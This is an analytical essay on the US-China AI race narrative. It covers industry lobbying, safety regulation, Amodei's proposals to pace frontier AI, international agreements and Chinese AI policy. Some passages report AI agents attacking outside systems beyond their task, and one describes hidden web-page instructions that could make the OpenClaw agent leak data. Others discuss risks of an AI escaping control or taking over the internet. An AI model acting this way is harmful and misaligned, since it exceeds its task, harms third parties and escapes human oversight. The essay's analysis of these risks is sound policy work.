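According to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of such a project.

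In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. The campaign may have helped defeat the bill, but Newsom's explanation doesn't show that the argument about China persuaded him.

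OpenAI used the same argument more widely in its March 2025 comments on the government's planned AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy it proposed. These included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright restrictions on training data. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that OpenAI also warned that state regulation could undermine national security and suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models.

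The industry has also put money into politics. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

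AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* concludes that the arms-race framing is a "critical asset" for American AI companies. That seems right, but it does not show that the threat is exaggerated. Altman's claim is poorly supported because nobody has found the project, and it would be no better supported if he had asked for nothing.

Companies' interests also differ. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tightening them. Many of the largest companies dislike the policy most closely associated with the race narrative, which would be odd if the narrative were only a sales pitch. The critics have connections too, so tracing the money does not show who is right. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funded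 two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

A better sign of sincerity is whether people keep to a claim when it works against their interests. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies and, in May 2026, favoured a plan for the government to test its models, so its fear of China is probably sincere. OpenAI favoured the same plan, despite having used China as an argument against state regulation a year earlier. But support for regulation is imperfect evidence of sincerity, because rules that a large company can afford may ruin a small competitor. David Sacks has made this argument about heavy compliance rules, according to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*.

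Many American executives who warn about China want similar things from the government and have found that these warnings help their lobbying. That record is a good reason not to treat the number of executives giving such warnings as evidence about China. The evidence has to come from Chinese actions and capabilities.

### Has the China argument weakened safety rules?

The China argument's effect on American regulation is easier to show than its effect on Beijing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the recurring ideas in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. One speaker wanted Congress to weigh national security and the abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead".

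Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the extreme form of this view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to move faster. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that leading without safeguards improves security overall. He argues that if each government drops its rules for fear of the other, both are left exposed to accidents and misuse, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

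Abiri sees a comparable tendency in Beijing. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a proposed blanket licensing requirement from their rules on generative AI, though they kept security assessments and strict controls on political content. He acknowledges the evidence about their motives is circumstantial. His claim that good regulation need not slow innovation also has limited support, since much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which are a poor guide to what testing a frontier model would cost.

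The clearest American case came on 21 May 2026, when President Trump called off an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have let companies voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

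Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to lobby against the order. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration might make it compulsory. Government agencies had also been fighting over who would do the testing. Trump publicly cited China as his reason for backing off, but the order had opponents who would have objected to it regardless of China.

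The decision was weak as a judgment about China. A company can keep developing its next model while the government tests the last one, so delaying a release need not slow research by the same amount. Chinese developers also cannot distil a model before its release. Testing would have cost American companies some sales and delayed useful tools for their customers. The order did not propose slow, compulsory approval of every model, which might well reduce the American lead.

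The China argument has not stopped regulation altogether. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned of losing the AI race to China, and the House of Representatives approved the ban in 2025, but it did not become law. That September California enacted SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, after Trump had ordered the Justice Department earlier that month to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Both state laws are milder than SB 1047.

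Trump later accepted some oversight when he and leading AI companies signed a safety accord on 29 September 2026. Competition with China had not ended in the four months since he called off the May order, so it cannot have been an absolute bar to safety measures. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies could abandon it.

These cases suggest that the China argument has delayed and softened American rules more than it has prevented them. The size of its effect is hard to judge, because companies would have resisted costly rules even if China had no AI industry.

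The argument also constrains people who want more regulation. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but according to Bauschard he thinks democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. By that rule, if American officials thought China was two months behind when it was really six, they would give up four months that companies could have spent making their systems safer. If they made the opposite mistake, they would lose the lead.

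## The case for competing and reducing risk together

Under Amodei's rule, American companies can take time to make AI safer, as long as they take no more time than their lead over China allows. The rule belongs to the third position in the debate, which combines competition with cooperation. Many people who hold this position want to keep advanced chips away from China, but they also think American caution can't prevent some dangers. An engineered virus would cross borders, and so would an AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

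The proposals require very different things of Beijing. Amodei's plan can start without any Chinese cooperation. A group of AI company employees, and a think tank that took up their request, want the two countries to prepare for an agreement they may never need. The AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want China to accept limits on its own AI development soon.

### Slowing down within the lead

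In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these risks. He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it well.

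His plan has three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

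*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's reasons for not slowing AI development by more than the American lead over China. He argued that Chinese projects that pulled ahead would run the alignment risks (the danger that AI does not do what its makers intend) that American companies "are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, he said, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He repeated Anthropic's calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to protect the lead. He has been more open to cooperation on biological weapons, and told CBS that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make them.

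The phrase "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. His main example of dangerous AI behaviour came from an American company, and he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. The case against a Chinese lead would be stronger if it rested on the military danger alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He restated the aim of coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. His reply to people who say that China will not slow down, as summarised in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,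 2026), is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs the three chip-control bills that congressional leaders want to add to the annual defence bill.

His most concrete new proposal is to limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

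Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, when a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days after training before using it for research on more capable models, but can use it for safety and security work immediately. Amodei calls this an experiment rather than a permanent commitment. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January at the earliest.

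Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He estimates that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. An American company that slows down alone will therefore usually lose its place to an American competitor before a Chinese one. That is a good reason to require the delay by law, so that it binds all the American companies at once.

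### Preparing for an agreement

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

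The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's three underlying claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace it is a good response. IFP found some empirical support for the first. The other two rested more on qualitative arguments, but IFP thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify preparation.

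IFP also defined "pacing" more precisely. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. AI could still advance much faster under this scheme than it does today.

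Of IFP's 23 recommendations, only one is specifically about talks with China. The United States would use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Six others would develop verification technology at home, including a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully check. Seven would extend the American lead through tighter chip controls, better protection against theft, and more data centres and electricity.

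This is the easiest version of the position to defend, because most of the measures would be useful even if China refused to cooperate. IFP chose them partly for that reason. Their main weakness is that they may not be ready in time. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, projects in a simple forecast that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. A verification system that took five years to build would be ready by 2032 but too late to help if full automation came in 2028.

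### Negotiating a slowdown now

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants faster action than Amodei proposes. The day after Amodei's second essay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed most of his legislative proposals but thought them far too weak. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then "try very hard" to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race to superintelligence. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

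That fallback is close to Amodei's policy. Neither plan would let China win if China refused all limits, but the AI Futures Project wants to seek Chinese consent before relying on the lead. The opening pause uses up that lead during negotiations, so China could gain by dragging them out. A deadline would weaken that incentive but leave less time to reach a deal.

One of the agreements the group suggests is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and track AI chips so that they could check on one another.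 People could keep using current AI systems that were safe.

MIRI's draft agreement would require the largest concessions from Beijing, which would have to accept outside checks and stop developing more powerful AI while it was still behind. Washington would also concede a great deal by no longer trying to be the first to build superintelligence. MIRI's researchers think the agreement is technically feasible but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

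### Is the lead long enough?

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but puts the usual American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. If only American companies slowed down, they would use up that lead before they got the time he wants. Long before that, they would reach the near-tie that Anthropic describes as dangerous in its *2028* paper.

He proposes export controls as a solution. If they slowed China by another year, American companies could use that year for safety work. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would roughly match the time he says this work requires. But he also fears that AI could cause catastrophic damage well before 2028. New controls would take time to have much effect, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already had.

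The AI Futures Project thinks making AI safe will take many years. The project's Eli Lifland writes that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend, even with help from AI. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with other countries.

Nobody has measured how long it would take to make AI safe, and part of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. If, to use invented numbers, two more years of work would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 3%, that would be a great reduction, but few people would call 3% very small. Amodei also believes that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks very small. Lifland takes him to mean that this is possible without an international agreement, but notes that Amodei never explicitly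 says so.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the proposed waits would gain. It assumes that the 60-90 day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
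| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges. By the model's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

If the estimates are roughly right, the United States could adopt the 60-90 day wait without using up even a six-month lead. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to reject the wait. But it would provide much less time than the year or two Amodei wants. To get the rest, the United States would have to slow China through controls or persuade it to slow down.

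### Could anyone enforce a deal?

Some supporters of the race, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think even Amodei's limited slowdown goes too far. The objection that a slowdown helps China is stronger against a long pause than against a wait of two or three months.

Gordon Goldstein makes a more detailed objection in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), published on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no policy positions. He was responding to a report Anthropic published in June, before Amodei's two essays. In it Anthropic said that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that past verification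 systems took decades to build. Anyone who quietly carried on while others paused "could inherit the lead".

Goldstein thinks Anthropic still understated the difficulty, because it did not mention China in this discussion. He considers China "unlikely to play ball" and thinks it has shown interest in AI safeguards largely to weaken the American advantage. Even so, he supports trying.

He offers little evidence about China's motives, and they may matter less than he suggests. A government that signs an agreement to restrain its rival can still comply with it, provided that others would notice if it cheated. Detecting cheating is the bigger problem, especially for MIRI's draft, because a single hidden project could defeat its purpose. Detection matters less for IFP's recommendations, which would test verification methods before anyone had to rely on them, and hardly at all for a domestic waiting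 period.

China would also have more reason to comply if its leaders feared advanced AI for their own sake. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith counts persuading them as one of those pieces, writing in the subtitle, "We need to make CHINA properly scared".

### Asking for restraint while widening the lead

Critics in both countries see a contradiction in asking China for restraint while trying to pull further ahead of it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that pacing AI would eventually require Chinese cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Shultz accuses Amodei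 of inflaming tensions with the country whose help the United States most needs.

The ministry's reaction is weak evidence that China would reject a deal. The ministry had obvious reasons to attack chip controls and, as Stan notes, it treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Xiang's criticism is harder to dismiss. Controls can help the United States win an agreement if it is willing to relax them in return. But Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination, which would leave China slowing down and still short of chips.

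*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. But China would have little reason to give in if it expected to be throttled after signing anyway. IFP's hope that a longer lead will give the United States more leverage faces the same difficulty.

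The terms of a slowdown also affect each country's willingness to agree to it. If both countries slowed at the same rate, the United States would stay ahead. If both had to stop at the same level of capability, China could catch up to that level, which would give it more reason to sign and American leaders less.

The contradiction matters less for modest agreements. In September 2026, China agreed to the channel for AI incidents while American chip controls were in force. A warning about an escaped AI system could help both countries, whichever was ahead. A slowdown lasting years would affect which country led in AI, so China is unlikely to accept one without knowing where it would stand at the end.

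## What the Chinese government wants from AI

Whether China would accept limits on advanced AI depends partly on what its government wants AI for. If Beijing is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, American leaders have reason to hurry, and a slowdown would require Beijing to give up its main goal. If it mostly wants AI in factories, hospitals and police stations, it could more easily forgo the most powerful future systems. Official plans are the easiest evidence to find, but they may not reflect the government's real priorities. Where it sends money and scarce chips is harder to hide.

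### The AI+ Initiative

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ Initiative, which tells provinces and ministries to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation (*Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, translated by CSET, 2025). Its numerical targets are for the use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), which are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90% by 2030. The cabinet did not define these rates, so officials will have some freedom to declare success.

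Most of the AI+ initiative is mundane, covering areas such as crop breeding, care for the elderly and public tenders. As Transformer points out, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. This is weaker evidence against a Chinese AGI project than it seems, because AI+ is a programme for spreading AI through the economy, like the Internet+ programme of 2015, and the State Council would not necessarily announce an AGI project there. The State Council also promised support for AI chips, new model designs and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which China needs to spread AI widely and would also need to build AGI.

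An emphasis on adoption also carries risks. The State Council wants AI used for "public security early warning", for policing the internet, and for "maintaining and shaping national security". This supports the fear that the CCP will use AI for repression, which it could do without reaching AGI.

### Half a sentence on general AI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, gives AI far more attention than the 2021 plan did. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six.

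China's 15th Five-Year Plan covers general AI in half a sentence. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translator seems to have added "actively", since the Chinese sentence, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only the verb "explore".

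The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose AI" than as "AGI". It could mean a system that is useful for many jobs rather than one that matches people at most of them. But Chinese researchers also use the term for AGI, so the wording alone doesn't show which the planners meant.

Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document. The consultancy reads the plan's use of "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that today's methods are the only route to more general AI. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention AGI. She concludes that policymakers see it as a longer-term goal.

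The plan therefore commits the state to some support for research on general AI, without a deadline or a budget. The planners were much firmer about chips. They promised "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology and demanded "decisive breakthroughs" in several fields, including integrated circuits. They could have used similar language to order a crash programme for AGI, but they did not.

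### What Xi has said

Xi's public statements on AI have been about catching up (as in the April 2025 speech that Chhabra cited), economic growth and human control. In July 2026 he spoke for the first time at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it "a new engine of world economic growth". He said it should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and remain "always under human control". He repeated the point about control to Trump at the White House in September, according to the Chinese account that Stan reports.

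Xi put the value of China's core "smart economy" industries at at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, they had reached or nearly reached its 2030 target four years early. The speech's firmest promises were to developing countries, including 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years.

Xi's comparison of AI to electricity suggests that he sees it as a technology that every country will eventually have and whose benefits come from wide use. If he expected a decisive strategic advantage from it, he would be more likely to compare it to the atomic bomb. But he was speaking to foreign guests at a conference on global governance, where he had good reason to sound reassuring. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his attendance as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority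 into a central part of its geopolitical strategy. Both readings could be true, because a government can want great influence from a technology that it expects every country to have.

### Where the money and chips go

China spends a lot of public money on AI but spreads it widely. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports in the DigiChina forum that some large banks were aiming in March for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20% price preference for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. Lawfare describes cities competing to subsidise AI developers, partly with vouchers for computing power. These policies help thousands of companies buy, sell and use technology, but do little to put any one laboratory ahead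 of OpenAI.

The state is also trying to get more work out of the chips China has. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains that a national computing network is meant to send jobs to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had built many data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. But this pooling helps little with training a frontier model, which normally takes a very large number of fast chips working closely together. Transformer finds no concerted government move to centralise compute, which it calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

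The ultra-large clusters are the main reason for doubt. The State Council's AI+ Initiative calls for faster progress in building them, while the Five-Year Plan promises feasibility studies. Such a cluster would be ordinary infrastructure if the state rented it to many companies, but giving all of it to one team would look much more like a race.

China's lack of a central project also proves less than Transformer suggests. The US government has not gathered the country's chips into one project either, yet American companies are plainly trying to build AGI. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, but American companies did not wait for one. The compute data is strong evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but much weaker evidence against Chinese companies pursuing AGI themselves.

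Those companies have had less money than their American rivals. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can pay for AI from its other businesses. Still, the American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and China's public plans don't come close to making up the difference.

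### The Chinese who do want AGI

The government has not stopped the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba from talking about their AGI ambitions. But Costigan thinks it has made clear that AGI should not become the country's only approach to AI, and companies have reasons to follow its lead. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public customers increasingly expected it.

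Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Both argue that true AGI must be embodied, meaning it has to act in the physical world, as a robot does.

This view makes Chinese policy harder to interpret. According to Triolo, the Five-Year Plan raises embodied AI to the same rank as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. China is probably spending on robots mainly because they could help offset its shrinking workforce. But if Zhu and Yao are right, that spending also funds progress towards AGI, and Americans who look only for giant data centres would miss it.

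Chinese developers may also be holding back out of necessity rather than choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, their priorities could change once they had more of both. Chinese restraint would then be a poor argument for selling China more chips, since the shortage may be causing it.

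### Reasons to doubt the reassuring reading

The forum post treats the half-sentence on general AI as a declaration that China will develop AGI, though it adds that the half-sentence's brevity suggests the planners did not understand what they were writing about. A commenter on the post argues that five-year plans matter more than other documents because officials' promotions usually depend on them. That is a fair point about plans in general, but an official can satisfy an instruction to "explore" by funding a few research projects.

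The plan's competitive language is better evidence of ambition. Its drafters want China to seize the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Chorzempa sees striking similarities with America's AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development. Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States. Researchers found the new plan much more confident. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, writes that for Beijing AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". If so, the comparison with electricity understates how much China's leaders expect from AI.

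Public information is scarcest on the armed forces and security services. Janes reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. An army can pursue this without AGI. But the documents that would describe the Chinese military's most ambitious projects are secret, so the absence of an AGI programme from published plans is weak evidence that the military doesn't have one.

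A large AGI project would still be hard to hide completely, and The Wire China saw no sign of one in 2025. Huawei makes so few AI chips that a secret cluster built from them would leave other customers short. A cluster of smuggled chips would be harder to notice, and a small programme seeking better methods instead of more compute might leave almost no trace. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that there is no enormous secret project, but much less confident that there are no smaller ones.

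### Did the American advances of 2026 change minds?

Most of the evidence that Beijing is not racing predates the American advances of 2026. In May, as Trump and Xi prepared to meet, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "scrambling everyone's priors" about what frontier models could do. In June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

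On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not online access to them through a programming interface. Officials called the change routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Within a week, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

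If Beijing expected the best model to bring lasting dominance, it would probably not let Chinese companies give theirs away. The new controls suggest that it wants the power to stop them, and that it now sees some models as strategic assets. But its motives appear mixed. A speaker on the Trivium China Podcast said in July that the state was weighing competitiveness, cybersecurity and the controllability of models against one another. Any of these concerns could lead officials to want control over which models leave the country.

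Chinese officials appear to have become more worried about what powerful models could do and less willing to let companies decide whether to release them. American advances may have caused this change, but the timing does not prove it, because Chinese models were also improving and Washington had been tightening its own controls for years. Xi still compared AI to electricity in July, after Mythos Preview had appeared, so at least in public he had not adopted the American idea of a race to AGI.

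### What Chinese AI law covers

Chinese companies already face more binding rules on AI than American ones do at the federal level. Since 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The government promises in the Five-Year Plan to strengthen registration, transparency and assessment.

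These rules mostly cover what the public sees. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it, although some of the worst risks from advanced AI could begin with internal use. Political control is also a large part of what officials mean by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly included political requirements. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes talks on catastrophic risk, but warns that parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A model can pass a Chinese safety test by refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square, but that refusal doesn't show whether it would help someone make a virus.

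Chinese officials have shown growing interest in catastrophic AI risk, mainly in non-binding documents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek released R1, China began to discuss such risks more concretely while still investing heavily in AI. Experts under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, publish an AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 version sorts risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The framework is voluntary, but a separate Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) suggests that it may preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

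Lawmakers have moved more slowly. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023. Legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law but created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of AGI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). That judgment fits a government that does not expect AGI in the next few years, which is concerning because such a government may prepare too late.

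Concordia AI's 2026 reports, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, show both the risk and official concern rising. In May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safeguards against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. In September, it reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and that a third version of the framework had been released. Experts had drafted AI laws by October, but the drafts do not bind companies.

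The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes part of China's approach as "trigger-based regulation". Officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete danger appears. They did this in March 2026 with OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security followed a week later with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on one social network. This approach works well for dangers that start small, but poorly for an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes control, because the first clear warning might be the disaster itself.

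### What would show a change of aim

The strongest sign that Beijing had started racing to AGI would be a decision to take scarce chips from several companies and give them to one laboratory. That would hurt businesses the government has spent years encouraging, so it would be hard to explain as ordinary industrial policy. An ultra-large cluster reserved for a single team would be nearly as strong a sign, as would state funding for one developer on the scale of American spending.

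A change in official language would be weaker evidence but easier to see. The next government work report is due in March 2027. If it mentioned AGI, and especially if it named a deadline and an agency in charge, the cautious reading of the 2026 plan would be out of date. Another vague promise to "explore" would give little reason to revise that reading.

Tighter limits on exporting models would be ambiguous, because Beijing could impose them to win a race, to keep dangerous tools from criminals or to gain leverage in negotiations. They would be more worrying if the government also withheld the best models from the Chinese public while the army and state laboratories kept using them.

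If China passed a law that let officials stop a company from training a dangerous model, or from using one internally, its leaders would be accepting slower progress for the sake of safety. Such a law would be much stronger evidence that they take safety seriously than another speech about human control.

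## How far behind Chinese AI is, and what a lead is worth

What China can do with AI depends on how good its models are and what its government wants. Estimates from 2026 put the best publicly released Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that range comes from differences in how the gap is estimated. The real gap may be wider, because developers can have stronger models than the ones they release.

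### How researchers count the months

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted back from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score. A closed model is one whose parameters its developer keeps private.

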